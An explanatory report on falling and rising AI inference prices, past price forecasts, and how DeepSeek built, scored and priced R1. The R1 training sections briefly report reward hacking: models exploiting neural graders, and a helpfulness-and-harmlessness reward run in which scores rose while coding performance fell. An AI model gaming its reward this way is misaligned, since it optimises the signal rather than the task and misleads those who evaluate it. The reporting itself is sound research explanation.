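Open-weight prices track costs imperfectly. If competition worked perfectly, every host would charge about the same for the same model at the same speed. In their earlier post, Gundlach and colleagues report that prices vary significantly between hosts and that a model's developer often charges much more than independent hosts do. Some of this variation comes from differences in speed, because serving fewer customers at once gives each a faster reply but raises the cost per token. Using the lowest price reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate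 it.

The choice of sample is a bigger weakness. When the MIT team included all open-weight models, not just those on the frontier, the price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold per year, which is less than the improvement in hardware alone. Taken at face value, that would mean no algorithmic progress. The decline was probably this slow because many developers were pursuing speed or other abilities that GPQA Diamond does not measure, though the team acknowledges in the earlier post that it did not quite know why a competitive market would show such a slow trend.

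By late 2026, open-weight models no longer set the lowest prices. Gundlach and colleagues had found that open-weight models dominated the low-cost and mid-cost parts of the GPQA Diamond frontier in November 2025. A year later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Meta's closed model Muse Ember cost $0.14 per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash cost $0.58 and scored eight points lower. Artificial Analysis also reported that OpenAI's closed models already held most of the cost-per-task frontier in September. We can't tell from list prices alone whether the closed developers had found cheaper ways to run models or were selling at little or no profit. Open-weight prices understate technical progress in the first case but remain a reasonable guide to cost in the second.

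*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates a somewhat lower rate of algorithmic progress. Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, needed the rate to model whether AI research could speed itself up, and pooled four estimates. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the MIT figure of 3.2-fold per year and split the rest equally among three others, two of the computation needed to train language models and one for image-recognition models. Two of these three imply about 2.5-fold to 2.7-fold per year, but the third counts only improvements that work at any scale and gives 1.1-fold.

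The pooled rate is 2.5-fold per year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. It only partly checks the MIT estimate, because half of it is that estimate and the rest concerns training costs, not running costs. Tadepalli's main objection is that the price-based figure relies on a few open-weight models over a short period. Another is that developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it, so part of the fall in running costs may reflect higher training costs.

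### How developers and hosts cut costs

A machine performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter (each one the model uses for that token), and it must also fetch those parameters from memory. Developers can therefore cut costs by reaching the same score with fewer active parameters, and hosts can do so by making each parameter cheaper to use.

One way to reach a given score with fewer parameters is to train on more text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For any training budget, some combination of N and D gives the best model. But a developer that expects heavy use has reason to choose a smaller N and a larger D, because the extra training is paid for once, while the smaller model saves money on every token it produces. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute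 Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, finds that models are consistently smaller, and trained on more data, than would be optimal for training alone. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold cut in the computation needed to run a model takes 10 to 100 times as much training.

Distillation trains a small model on the output of a large one. The developer has the large model solve many problems, may discard the wrong answers, and trains the small model to reproduce the remaining solutions step by step. These solutions contain complete, consistent reasoning, which is scarce in ordinary text. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so test scores may exaggerate the savings.

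Mixture of experts reduces the number of active parameters without shrinking the whole model. The developer divides much of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and trains a small router to send each token to a few of them. Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses about 95 billion for each token, as its name indicates. It therefore needs about 4% of the arithmetic that a conventional, or dense, model of the same total size would need. (DeepSeek-R1 has a similar design.)

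The machine still needs enough memory for every expert, and the routing adds overhead, so the method suits large services better than small ones. In the MIT data, dense open-weight models were the most cost-efficient at low scores but leveled off at around 60% on GPQA Diamond. Mixture-of-experts models made up much of the frontier above that score. They also tended to be newer, so the design may not account for all of their advantage.

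Lower numerical precision means storing each parameter in fewer bits. Developers have commonly used 16 bits per parameter. Rounding to 8 or 4 bits makes each parameter less exact but cuts the memory needed to a half or a quarter and lets the machine fetch the parameters correspondingly faster. For example, Willison lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 304 billion parameters in 167 gigabytes, or about 4.4 bits per parameter. At 16 bits it would take up 608 gigabytes.

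Rounding after training can introduce errors, so some developers simulate it during training to let the model adjust. Moonshot, a Chinese company, did this with its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. Willison reports that a developer ran the model on two desktop computers at about 15 tokens per second.

Serving many users at once lowers the cost per token because the users share the memory traffic. Once a machine has fetched a parameter from memory, it can use it to compute the next token for one user or for fifty. When there are few users, fetching the parameter usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

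An invented example shows how these savings combine. Suppose a machine rents for $18 an hour and can read 20,000 gigabytes of memory per second. It runs a dense model with 200 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 400 gigabytes. The machine can read the whole model 50 times per second and generates one token per read for a single user. That makes 180,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of $100 per million.

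| Change | Memory read for each step | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 400 GB | $100 |
| Fifty users served together | 400 GB | $2 |
| Model half the size, same score | 200 GB | $1 |
| One byte per parameter instead of two | 100 GB | $0.50 |

Because the factors multiply, several moderate improvements can produce a 200-fold fall in cost. Real savings are smaller than in the example because the machine must also store and reread each user's text, and beyond a certain number of users, arithmetic limits its speed. The example also shows why a popular model can be cheaper to run than an identical one with few customers.

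Using fewer tokens also makes a task cheaper. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 matched that score in December with about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost roughly three times as much, and a chart of per-token prices would show only that increase. Because of the higher token price, Epoch AI calculates that the cost of reaching the score fell only about threefold over the eight months. That is a rate of about fivefold per year.

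Differences in token use also affect comparisons between models on sale at the same time. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions.

Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 had identical input and output prices in November 2026, and both scored 36 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' combined score from nine tests. Yet Ember cost $0.14 per task and Haiku cost $0.41. Ember produced about a third as many output tokens, and Meta charged 60% less for cached input, which makes up most of the cost of long, multi-step tasks.

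### Why the best models became more expensive to run

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running whichever model held the record on each test. It rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, depending on the test. These trends are rough because the data include only seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other tests, but there is little doubt that the cost rose. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, in December 2024.

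The price of reaching a fixed score can fall while the cost of reaching the record score rises, because the two trends involve different models. Newer, cheaper models can reach an old score, but each new record comes from a new model, often a larger one that reasons for longer. Suppose the price of a fixed score falls fivefold in a year while the cost of the record triples. At the end of the year, reaching the new record score costs 15 times as much as reaching the old one.

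Meta's two models show how wide that difference can be. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents Muse Ember as a model for AI agents' routine work, such as extracting information or handling parts of a coding job. The larger Muse Wonder scored 44 on the Intelligence Index in November 2026, eight points more than Ember, but cost $6.95 per task, about 50 times as much. The last few points are expensive with other companies' models too. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $2.75 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored one point less, at $1.04.

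A product line can become more expensive to use even when its token prices stay the same. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost an estimated $0.26 per task in July 2026, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 at $0.55 per task, with Meta's token prices unchanged. Artificial Analysis often revises the tests in its index, so the two costs are not exactly comparable. Meanwhile, the cost of reaching a given score was falling. Muse Spark 1.1 matched the score of the older GPT-5.4, which cost $0.89 per task.

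Some of the apparent progress in AI therefore comes from spending more. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much by fitting the trend in scores with and without a control for cost. Among price-performance frontier models, controlling for cost roughly halved the rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond, but reduced it by only about 15% to 20% on SWE-bench Verified and the Mock AIME. Among the seven GPQA Diamond record holders, it made no difference to the trend, though seven models are too few to be conclusive.

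Record scores are expensive partly because of how models are tested. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains that testers often raise the spending limit until extra spending stops improving the score (METR, 2026). This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it measures the score at close to the maximum useful cost, and most customers would stop spending earlier.

Rising costs can also mean that a model is doing more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates models that spend more on the same task from models that take on larger tasks. A model that spends $50 on a job that would take an engineer a week may be a bargain, even if last year's best model never spent more than $1 on any task. The 3-fold to 18-fold rise is mostly the less welcome kind, higher spending on the same tasks, because the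 questions in the three tests stayed the same.

The philosopher Toby Ord and the research group Epoch AI disagree about whether this makes advanced AI lastingly expensive. Ord argues that recent progress relies on models writing longer outputs, and that developers can't spread the cost of these over many customers, as they can with training, because it recurs with every use. Epoch AI replies that Ord's comparison includes only models that were the best available at release, so it misses how quickly a given ability becomes cheaper afterwards. At the fastest rate Epoch AI considers plausible, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

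Both arguments can be right about different customers. Someone who always needs the best model faces rising costs, while someone who can wait a year or two for the same ability pays far less. Epoch AI also expects a limit to how far costs can fall, because below some number of parameters a model is probably too small to handle long, varied tasks, however well its developer distills it.

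## What people predicted about AI prices

Very few people published numerical forecasts of AI prices. The best record comes from a survey that Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher who studies attacks on AI models, put on his website in November 2024. By his account, his readers' price forecasts were far too high. Extending the recent price trend would have given a nearly correct answer for late 2026, while reasoning from the price of computer chips would have given an answer at least 29 times too high.

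### Carlini's survey

Carlini (2024) complained in *You should forecast the future of AI* that confident opinions about AI are often too vague to refute. For example, "AIs can never reason" is much harder to test than a claim about passing a particular university's exam. He therefore wrote roughly 30 questions that events would settle. For half of them, readers gave the probability that something would happen. For the other half, they gave a numerical range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Readers could skip questions and stay anonymous, and Carlini offered to email them every January from 2026 to 2030 to show how their predictions were holding up.

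One of Carlini's range questions was about the price of a fixed level of capability. He asked what it would cost, in 2027 and in 2030, to get a million words from a system at least as good as the best one available when he wrote.

In a retrospective on his site in early 2025, Carlini judged that respondents had been far too pessimistic about this price. He had expected their guesses to be 5 to 10 times lower. A gap of that size equals 8 to 12 months of decline if prices fall tenfold per year, or about a year and a half to two years if they fall threefold per year.

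Carlini's verdict was provisional, because the first resolution date, in 2027, has not arrived. He was comparing the guesses with prices at the time and with his own expectations, which already included much cheaper AI. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) described himself as very uncertain about the next few years, but even in his less dramatic scenario costs kept falling considerably. His respondents were volunteers from one website's readership, with no prize for accuracy.

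### What a million words costs now

In November 2024, the best public model on hard science questions was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI reported scored 73% on GPQA Diamond. It cost $60 per million output tokens. A million words is about 1.33 million tokens, at three quarters of a word per token, so a million words from o1-preview cost about $80.

GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 75% on the same test, has cost $1.20 per million output tokens, or $1.60 per million words, since OpenAI cut its price in July 2026. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Ember cost $0.50 per million output tokens, or 67 cents per million words. GPT-6 Luna is probably no weaker than the model it replaced, so 67 cents is probably the right answer, though $1.60 is safer. Google's cheapest new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, is unlikely to lower the figure, since Willison found it "not too far off the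 price of its much bigger siblings".

The price therefore fell by a factor of 50 to 120 in two years, or a factor of 7 to 11 per year. But the size of the fall depends on which model counts as the best of late 2024. Many programmers would have named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost $15 per million output tokens. Starting from that price, the fall is only a factor of 12 to 30.

Providers also charge for hidden reasoning at the output rate. If a model writes four tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer, a million words of answers costs five times as much as the answers alone. That would have been $400 with o1-preview and would be $3.33 to $8 now. The proportional fall in cost stays the same only if the old and new models reason at similar length.

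Much of the decline came almost immediately. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI released o3-mini, which could beat o1-preview on GPQA Diamond and cost $4.40 per million output tokens. At that price, a million words cost less than $6, which may partly explain why the guesses for 2027 looked so high to Carlini. The price has fallen only another fourfold to ninefold since o3-mini's release.

### Extrapolating from chips or from prices

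A cautious forecaster in November 2024 might have assumed that AI would get cheaper at the same rate as the chips it runs on. A suitable figure had come out a month earlier. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, estimated the trend for leading data-center processors, and Epoch AI explains that the prices include the surrounding server and are adjusted for inflation. At that rate, the cost of a million words after t years would be

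$80 / 1.3^t,

which is $47 after two years, a fall of less than twofold.

Chips then improved somewhat faster. In a later estimate, Epoch AI weighted 24 chips by how much buyers spent on them and found that performance per dollar rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It rose by about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. Even two years of doubling would only have cut the cost to $20.

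Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had published a much steeper trend two weeks before Carlini's survey. In *Welcome to LLMflation* (2024), he estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling tenfold every year. Applying that rate to Carlini's question would have given an answer close to the outcome.

| Basis | Fall over two years | Cost of a million words |
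|---|---|---|
| Chips improve 30% a year (Rahman) | 1.7× | $47 |
| Chips improve 49% a year (Epoch AI, with hindsight) | 2.2× | $36 |
| Prices fall tenfold a year (Appenzeller) | 100× | $0.80 |
| Late 2026, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 50× | $1.60 |
| Late 2026, with GPT-6 Luna | 120× | $0.67 |

Better chips account for only about a tenth to a fifth of the price decline, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the separate causes add up. Even an accurate chip forecast would therefore have been a poor price forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits two forecasters of AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, with coming fairly close on computing power per dollar, but that measure doesn't include how much computing a model will need to reach a given score.

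### Whether the steep trends were forecasts

Appenzeller described past prices by tracking the cheapest model that scored at least 42 on MMLU, using the average of input and output prices. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only such model, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, the small open-weight model Llama 3.2 3B cost $0.06, a thousandth as much. For a score of 83, which required a GPT-4-class model, the price had fallen 62-fold since March 2023, or about 12-fold per year.

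He wrote that it was "very hard to predict" whether the fall in prices would continue, and that the rate might slow. He reasoned that the fall had several independent causes, some of which could run out. For instance, developers can't keep halving the number of bits per parameter indefinitely.

His caution was justified for the lower score. A tenfold annual fall would have taken the price from 6 cents to about 0.16 cents by June 2026. The cheapest model on the veprompts price tracker that month cost 1.5 cents, so by that source the price had fallen at most fourfold.

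Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same claim with fewer reservations. In February 2025, he wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months" (Altman, 2025). He compared this with Moore's law, which he put at a doubling every 18 months, and wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Willison (2025) quoted the passage on his blog.

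Altman's example doesn't fit the models he named. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens at launch, a fifth of GPT-4's price. Altman may have meant GPT-4o mini, which cost about 140 times less than GPT-4, but it scored lower than GPT-4 on MMLU. A 150-fold fall over 16 months also works out to about 43-fold per year, much faster than the rule it was supposed to illustrate.

Altman gave no end date, so his statement was a description too, although comparing it with Moore's law invites readers to extend it. Extended to December 2026, it implies a further 68-fold fall, which would cut a large developer's price for GPT-4-level performance from 18 cents per million tokens to about a quarter of a cent. The actual price was still about 20 cents in November. The fourfold to ninefold fall since o3-mini is also far short of 68-fold. The rule does better for newer abilities, since Roodman found that the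 cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold per year on average.

In July 2025, Altman told an audience that it looked as though "we're about to deliver on 'intelligence too cheap to meter'" (Fortune, 2025). Nobody can grade this prediction because it gives no price or date.

### Forecasts on prediction sites

Fewer than ten other public questions about AI prices are easy to find, and most drew a few dozen participants at most. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 31 people answered *Will OpenAI reduce the cost of the GPT-4 API* (2023), which opened that June. They gave a 43% chance that OpenAI would cut the price by at least two thirds before 2024. OpenAI did so on November 6, when it launched GPT-4 Turbo at a third of GPT-4's input price. The forecast's Brier score was 0.32, slightly worse than a 50% forecast would have scored, because it put the chance of a cut too low.

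Traders, by contrast, underestimated the price of OpenAI's next large model. *How much will gpt-4.5 inference cost?*, a play-money market on Manifold, defined the price as a blend of two parts input to one part output. By that measure, GPT-4 cost $40 per million tokens. At one point the market gave a 58% chance of a price below $30 and a 13% chance of $100 to $300. With more play money in the market, those chances were 50% and 6%. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at a blended price of exactly $100. At least one trader had bet on the $30 to $100 range thinking it included $100, so the 6% makes the forecast look slightly worse than it was. Still, the market gave a 50% chance to a price less than a third of the actual one.

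The mistaken prediction was about the price of flagship AI models. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's review of three years of list prices, finds that flagships became cheaper and then more expensive again.

Other traders overestimated how quickly OpenAI would cut prices across its range. Manifold's *Will OpenAI inference costs fall by 100x over the next 18 months?* ran until March 2026. The answer would be yes if OpenAI sold either its best model or its small, fast model for about a hundredth of the original price. Traders put the probability at 32% at one point and 16% at another. With two months left, a trader pointed out that the best model still cost over 30 times the required price. Traders also disagreed about whether to compare models of equal quality or models in the same tier. On the first reading, a cheap new model that beat GPT-4o could have counted.

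Only one of these markets fixed the level of ability, and it limited tokens instead of dollars. In December 2024, OpenAI announced record scores for o3 on puzzles, programming and math, using enormous amounts of reasoning. In Manifold's *Before 2028, will any AI model achieve the same or greater benchmarks*, traders bet on whether another model would match those scores with no more than a million tokens per question. An early snapshot shows a probability of 69%. The market resolved yes in late December 2025, two years before the deadline. The traders were right to think it likely but probably expected it later. Only ten people took part, and the price per token could have risen in the meantime.

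Manifold's *What will the inference cost of the best publicly available LM be* measures the cost of the best public model of 2030 by how many 2,000-word documents it can read for a dollar, writing five words about each. The market had just five traders, and they put about 65% on fewer than ten documents. GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens, can already read about 37. They therefore expected the best model of 2030 to cost several times more per word than OpenAI's flagship did in 2026.

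The remaining questions add little evidence. Only seven people forecast the January 2025 price of GPT-4 tokens in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*. Solflare's *How low will the OpenAI GPT 5.5 input token price get* lists bets on one model's price falling to between $1 and $4 per million input tokens during 2026. If OpenAI replaces the model, a successor can count.

Larger forecasting exercises have mostly covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs expert panels, asked participants in its 2022 tournament to forecast the price of computing power, which is again the hardware trend. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces questions on benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, but does not mention prices.

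### Forecasts of rising costs

The research firm Gartner published two forecasts in 2026 that appear to contradict each other. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that running a model with a trillion parameters would cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. In August, Gartner (2026) predicted that the cost of running AI for each "agentic workflow", a job that a model carries out in many steps, would rise more than fivefold through 2028.

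Gartner's March forecast is for a model of fixed size. It predicts a 90% fall over five years, or about 1.6-fold per year, which is little more than the improvement in chips. The forecast leaves out the savings from reaching the same score with a smaller model, so it does not conflict with a much faster fall for a fixed level of capability. Gartner also expected providers to keep part of the savings.

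In its August forecast, Gartner expects companies to give models longer and more complex jobs. It had estimated in March that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. Both forecasts could come true while the price of reaching any particular score falls tenfold each year. The August forecast will be hard to grade because Gartner's announcement does not define a standard workflow, so the result in 2028 will depend on which jobs a judge compares.

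## DeepSeek-R1: how it was made, how it scored and what it cost

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on math and coding tests at about a twenty-seventh of the price per token. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Press reports tied the fall to a claim that DeepSeek had built its model for about $6 million. That figure, which DeepSeek had published in December, covered only what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final training of an earlier model, V3.

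DeepSeek was already established and had substantial funding when it made R1. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, traces the company to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that invested in 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021. High-Flyer spun DeepSeek off in May 2023 and was its only funder. By January 2025, DeepSeek had about 150 employees.

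### The base model

DeepSeek made R1 by training its V3 model further. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. In most layers, each token passes through one expert that all tokens share and 8 of 256 others selected by a router.

Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which leaves some chips overloaded and others idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty in the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small bias to each expert's routing score. After every training step, the software lowered the bias for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

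DeepSeek also saved memory. To write its next token, a model uses stored data about every earlier token in the conversation. V3 compresses this data, a technique DeepSeek introduced in its previous model, V2. Patel and colleagues say this cuts the storage by about 93% compared with the standard design. DeepSeek also did much of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections, made to comply with US export rules. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 scored 59% on GPQA Diamond, ahead of GPT-4o's 50% but behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 65%.

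### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to turn V3's base version into an experimental model called R1-Zero. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers usually begin by having the model imitate worked solutions, but DeepSeek skipped that step because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried.

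DeepSeek chose problems whose answers software could check. For math, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for programming, it ran the model's code on test cases. The model earned equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for separating its working from its answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not grade the working itself. It also avoided using another neural network to grade answers, because a model in training can learn to exploit that network's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

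DeepSeek turned rewards into training signals using Group Relative Policy Optimization, which it had introduced eleven months earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes 16 answers to a question, and answer i receives an "advantage"

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r_i is its reward. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the four correct answers more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely. If all 16 follow the format, the format reward raises every total equally and cancels out.

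| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare correct answer to a hard question. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

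This is why the quality of the base model matters. If a model solves each problem 1% of the time, about 85% of its groups of 16 answers will contain no correct one. R1-Zero initially solved 15.6% of the 2024 AIME problems. At that rate, if all problems were equally hard, only about 7% of groups would contain no correct answer.

Two brakes keep each update from going too far. Let ρ be the probability that the updated model would write a given answer, divided by the probability that the old model would. Training then maximizes the average, over all the answers, of

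min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD.

The clip function limits ρ to a set range, so making a good answer more likely beyond that range brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, which let the model change a lot over the whole run.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. This is hard when the model may reverse its reasoning halfway through. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dropping this network reduces the number of model copies in memory from three to two. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a small model, PPO came close to the group method after careful tuning,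 so the group method's advantage was mostly that it needed fewer computing resources and was more convenient.

Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 answers to each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, so R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The answers also grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent over the run. Score and length both jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens.

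DeepSeek acknowledges that the training text for V3, R1-Zero's base model, contained a great deal of step-by-step reasoning about math and code. V3 therefore already produced these behaviors occasionally, and reinforcement learning could select and strengthen them.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it did poorly at general tasks such as writing. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to V3's base version and trained it in four stages.

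DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Most began as correct R1-Zero answers, which human annotators and V3 rewrote in a conversational, first-person style. DeepSeek cautions that R1's vivid way of thinking aloud mainly reflects this engineering and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

DeepSeek then ran a second round of reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. In the third stage, it had the resulting model answer many more questions and kept only the correct, readable answers, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, then fine-tuned V3's base version on the whole set.

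The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. For the final 400 steps, DeepSeek added neural networks that scored how helpful and harmless the answers were. It kept this phase short because longer training led to reward hacking. In one experiment, the scores rose while the model's performance on programming problems fell.

The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, Nature, September 2025), reports scores after each stage of training.

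| Test | R1-Zero | After first fine-tuning | After reasoning training | After second fine-tuning | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

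The later stages mainly made R1 much better at programming contests and typical user requests. They did little for its math and lowered its GPQA Diamond score by four points, so most of its ability in math and science came from V3 and a single run of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It did not apply reinforcement learning to these models. According to DeepSeek (2025), the two largest performed on par with o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. This kind of distillation is very cheap, which Epoch AI sees as a possible reason why OpenAI kept its models' full reasoning secret.

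### R1's scores beside o1's

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 that September, about four months before R1.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 92.2% | 90.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |
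| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces rating | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 53.3% | 61.7% |

R1 and o1 each lead on five of the ten tests. (Epoch AI counts six wins for o1 out of eleven because DeepSeek listed Codeforces twice, once as a rating and once as a percentile.) Several differences are too small to mean much. R1's lead on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, equals about a fifth of a problem. The largest differences favor o1, which is 17 points ahead on obscure facts and 8 points ahead on editing code.

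DeepSeek ran R1's tests itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI, so the test conditions may have differed. It did this because it had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China. Developers also choose which tests to publish, which is why Epoch AI thought o1 was probably somewhat better overall. Patel and colleagues say that DeepSeek left out benchmarks on which R1 did not lead, but the table includes five such benchmarks.

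Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain R1's results, because R1 also did well on the 2024 Chinese high-school math olympiad, which took place after V3's training text ends in July 2024. R1 scored 79% on it, compared with 43% for V3 and 68% for o1-mini. The 2024 AIME took place before that cutoff, and although DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions word for word, it could not rule out paraphrases.

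Chatbot Arena provided an independent check based on users' votes. On January 24, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in the ranking adjusted for style and length. However, OpenAI had announced in December that a newer model, o3, scored much higher than o1, though customers could not yet use it.

### Licence and launch price

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, modify and sell it without permission. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, an English version of the Chinese announcement, adds that DeepSeek changed its user agreement to let customers train other models on R1's output.

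People who ran their own copies of R1 did not get the filter DeepSeek uses on its service. On the company's set of 1,120 risky questions, 25% of R1's answers were unsafe without the filter, compared with 8.5% with it and 9% for o1.

At launch, R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, according to Kowatek's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1. R1's blended price was $0.96 and o1's was $26.25, 27 times as much.

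That ratio compares what two companies charged and is a poor measure of how efficient their models were. Epoch AI thought the difference came mostly from OpenAI's large markup, with DeepSeek selling close to cost. Patel and colleagues also believed DeepSeek was making no money on R1.

DeepSeek's price list complicates this account. Willison listed V3's regular prices, due to start in February, as $0.27 for input and $1.10 for output, about half of R1's. The two models have the same design and size, so either V3 was sold at a loss or R1's price included some profit. Long reasoning raises the cost per token, which may explain part of the difference.

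Google released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. Patel and colleagues report that it was considerably cheaper than R1 and beat it on the three benchmarks for which Google had published scores.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated its training costs by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. It published V3's figures in December 2024 and R1's in the supplement to the Nature paper.

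| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
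| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The V3 report states that its total excludes earlier research and trial runs. The total also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting data. The rent is hypothetical because DeepSeek did not rent the servers, as Data Center Dynamics points out. V3's fine-tuning also used reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours listed for fine-tuning can hardly include training that model.

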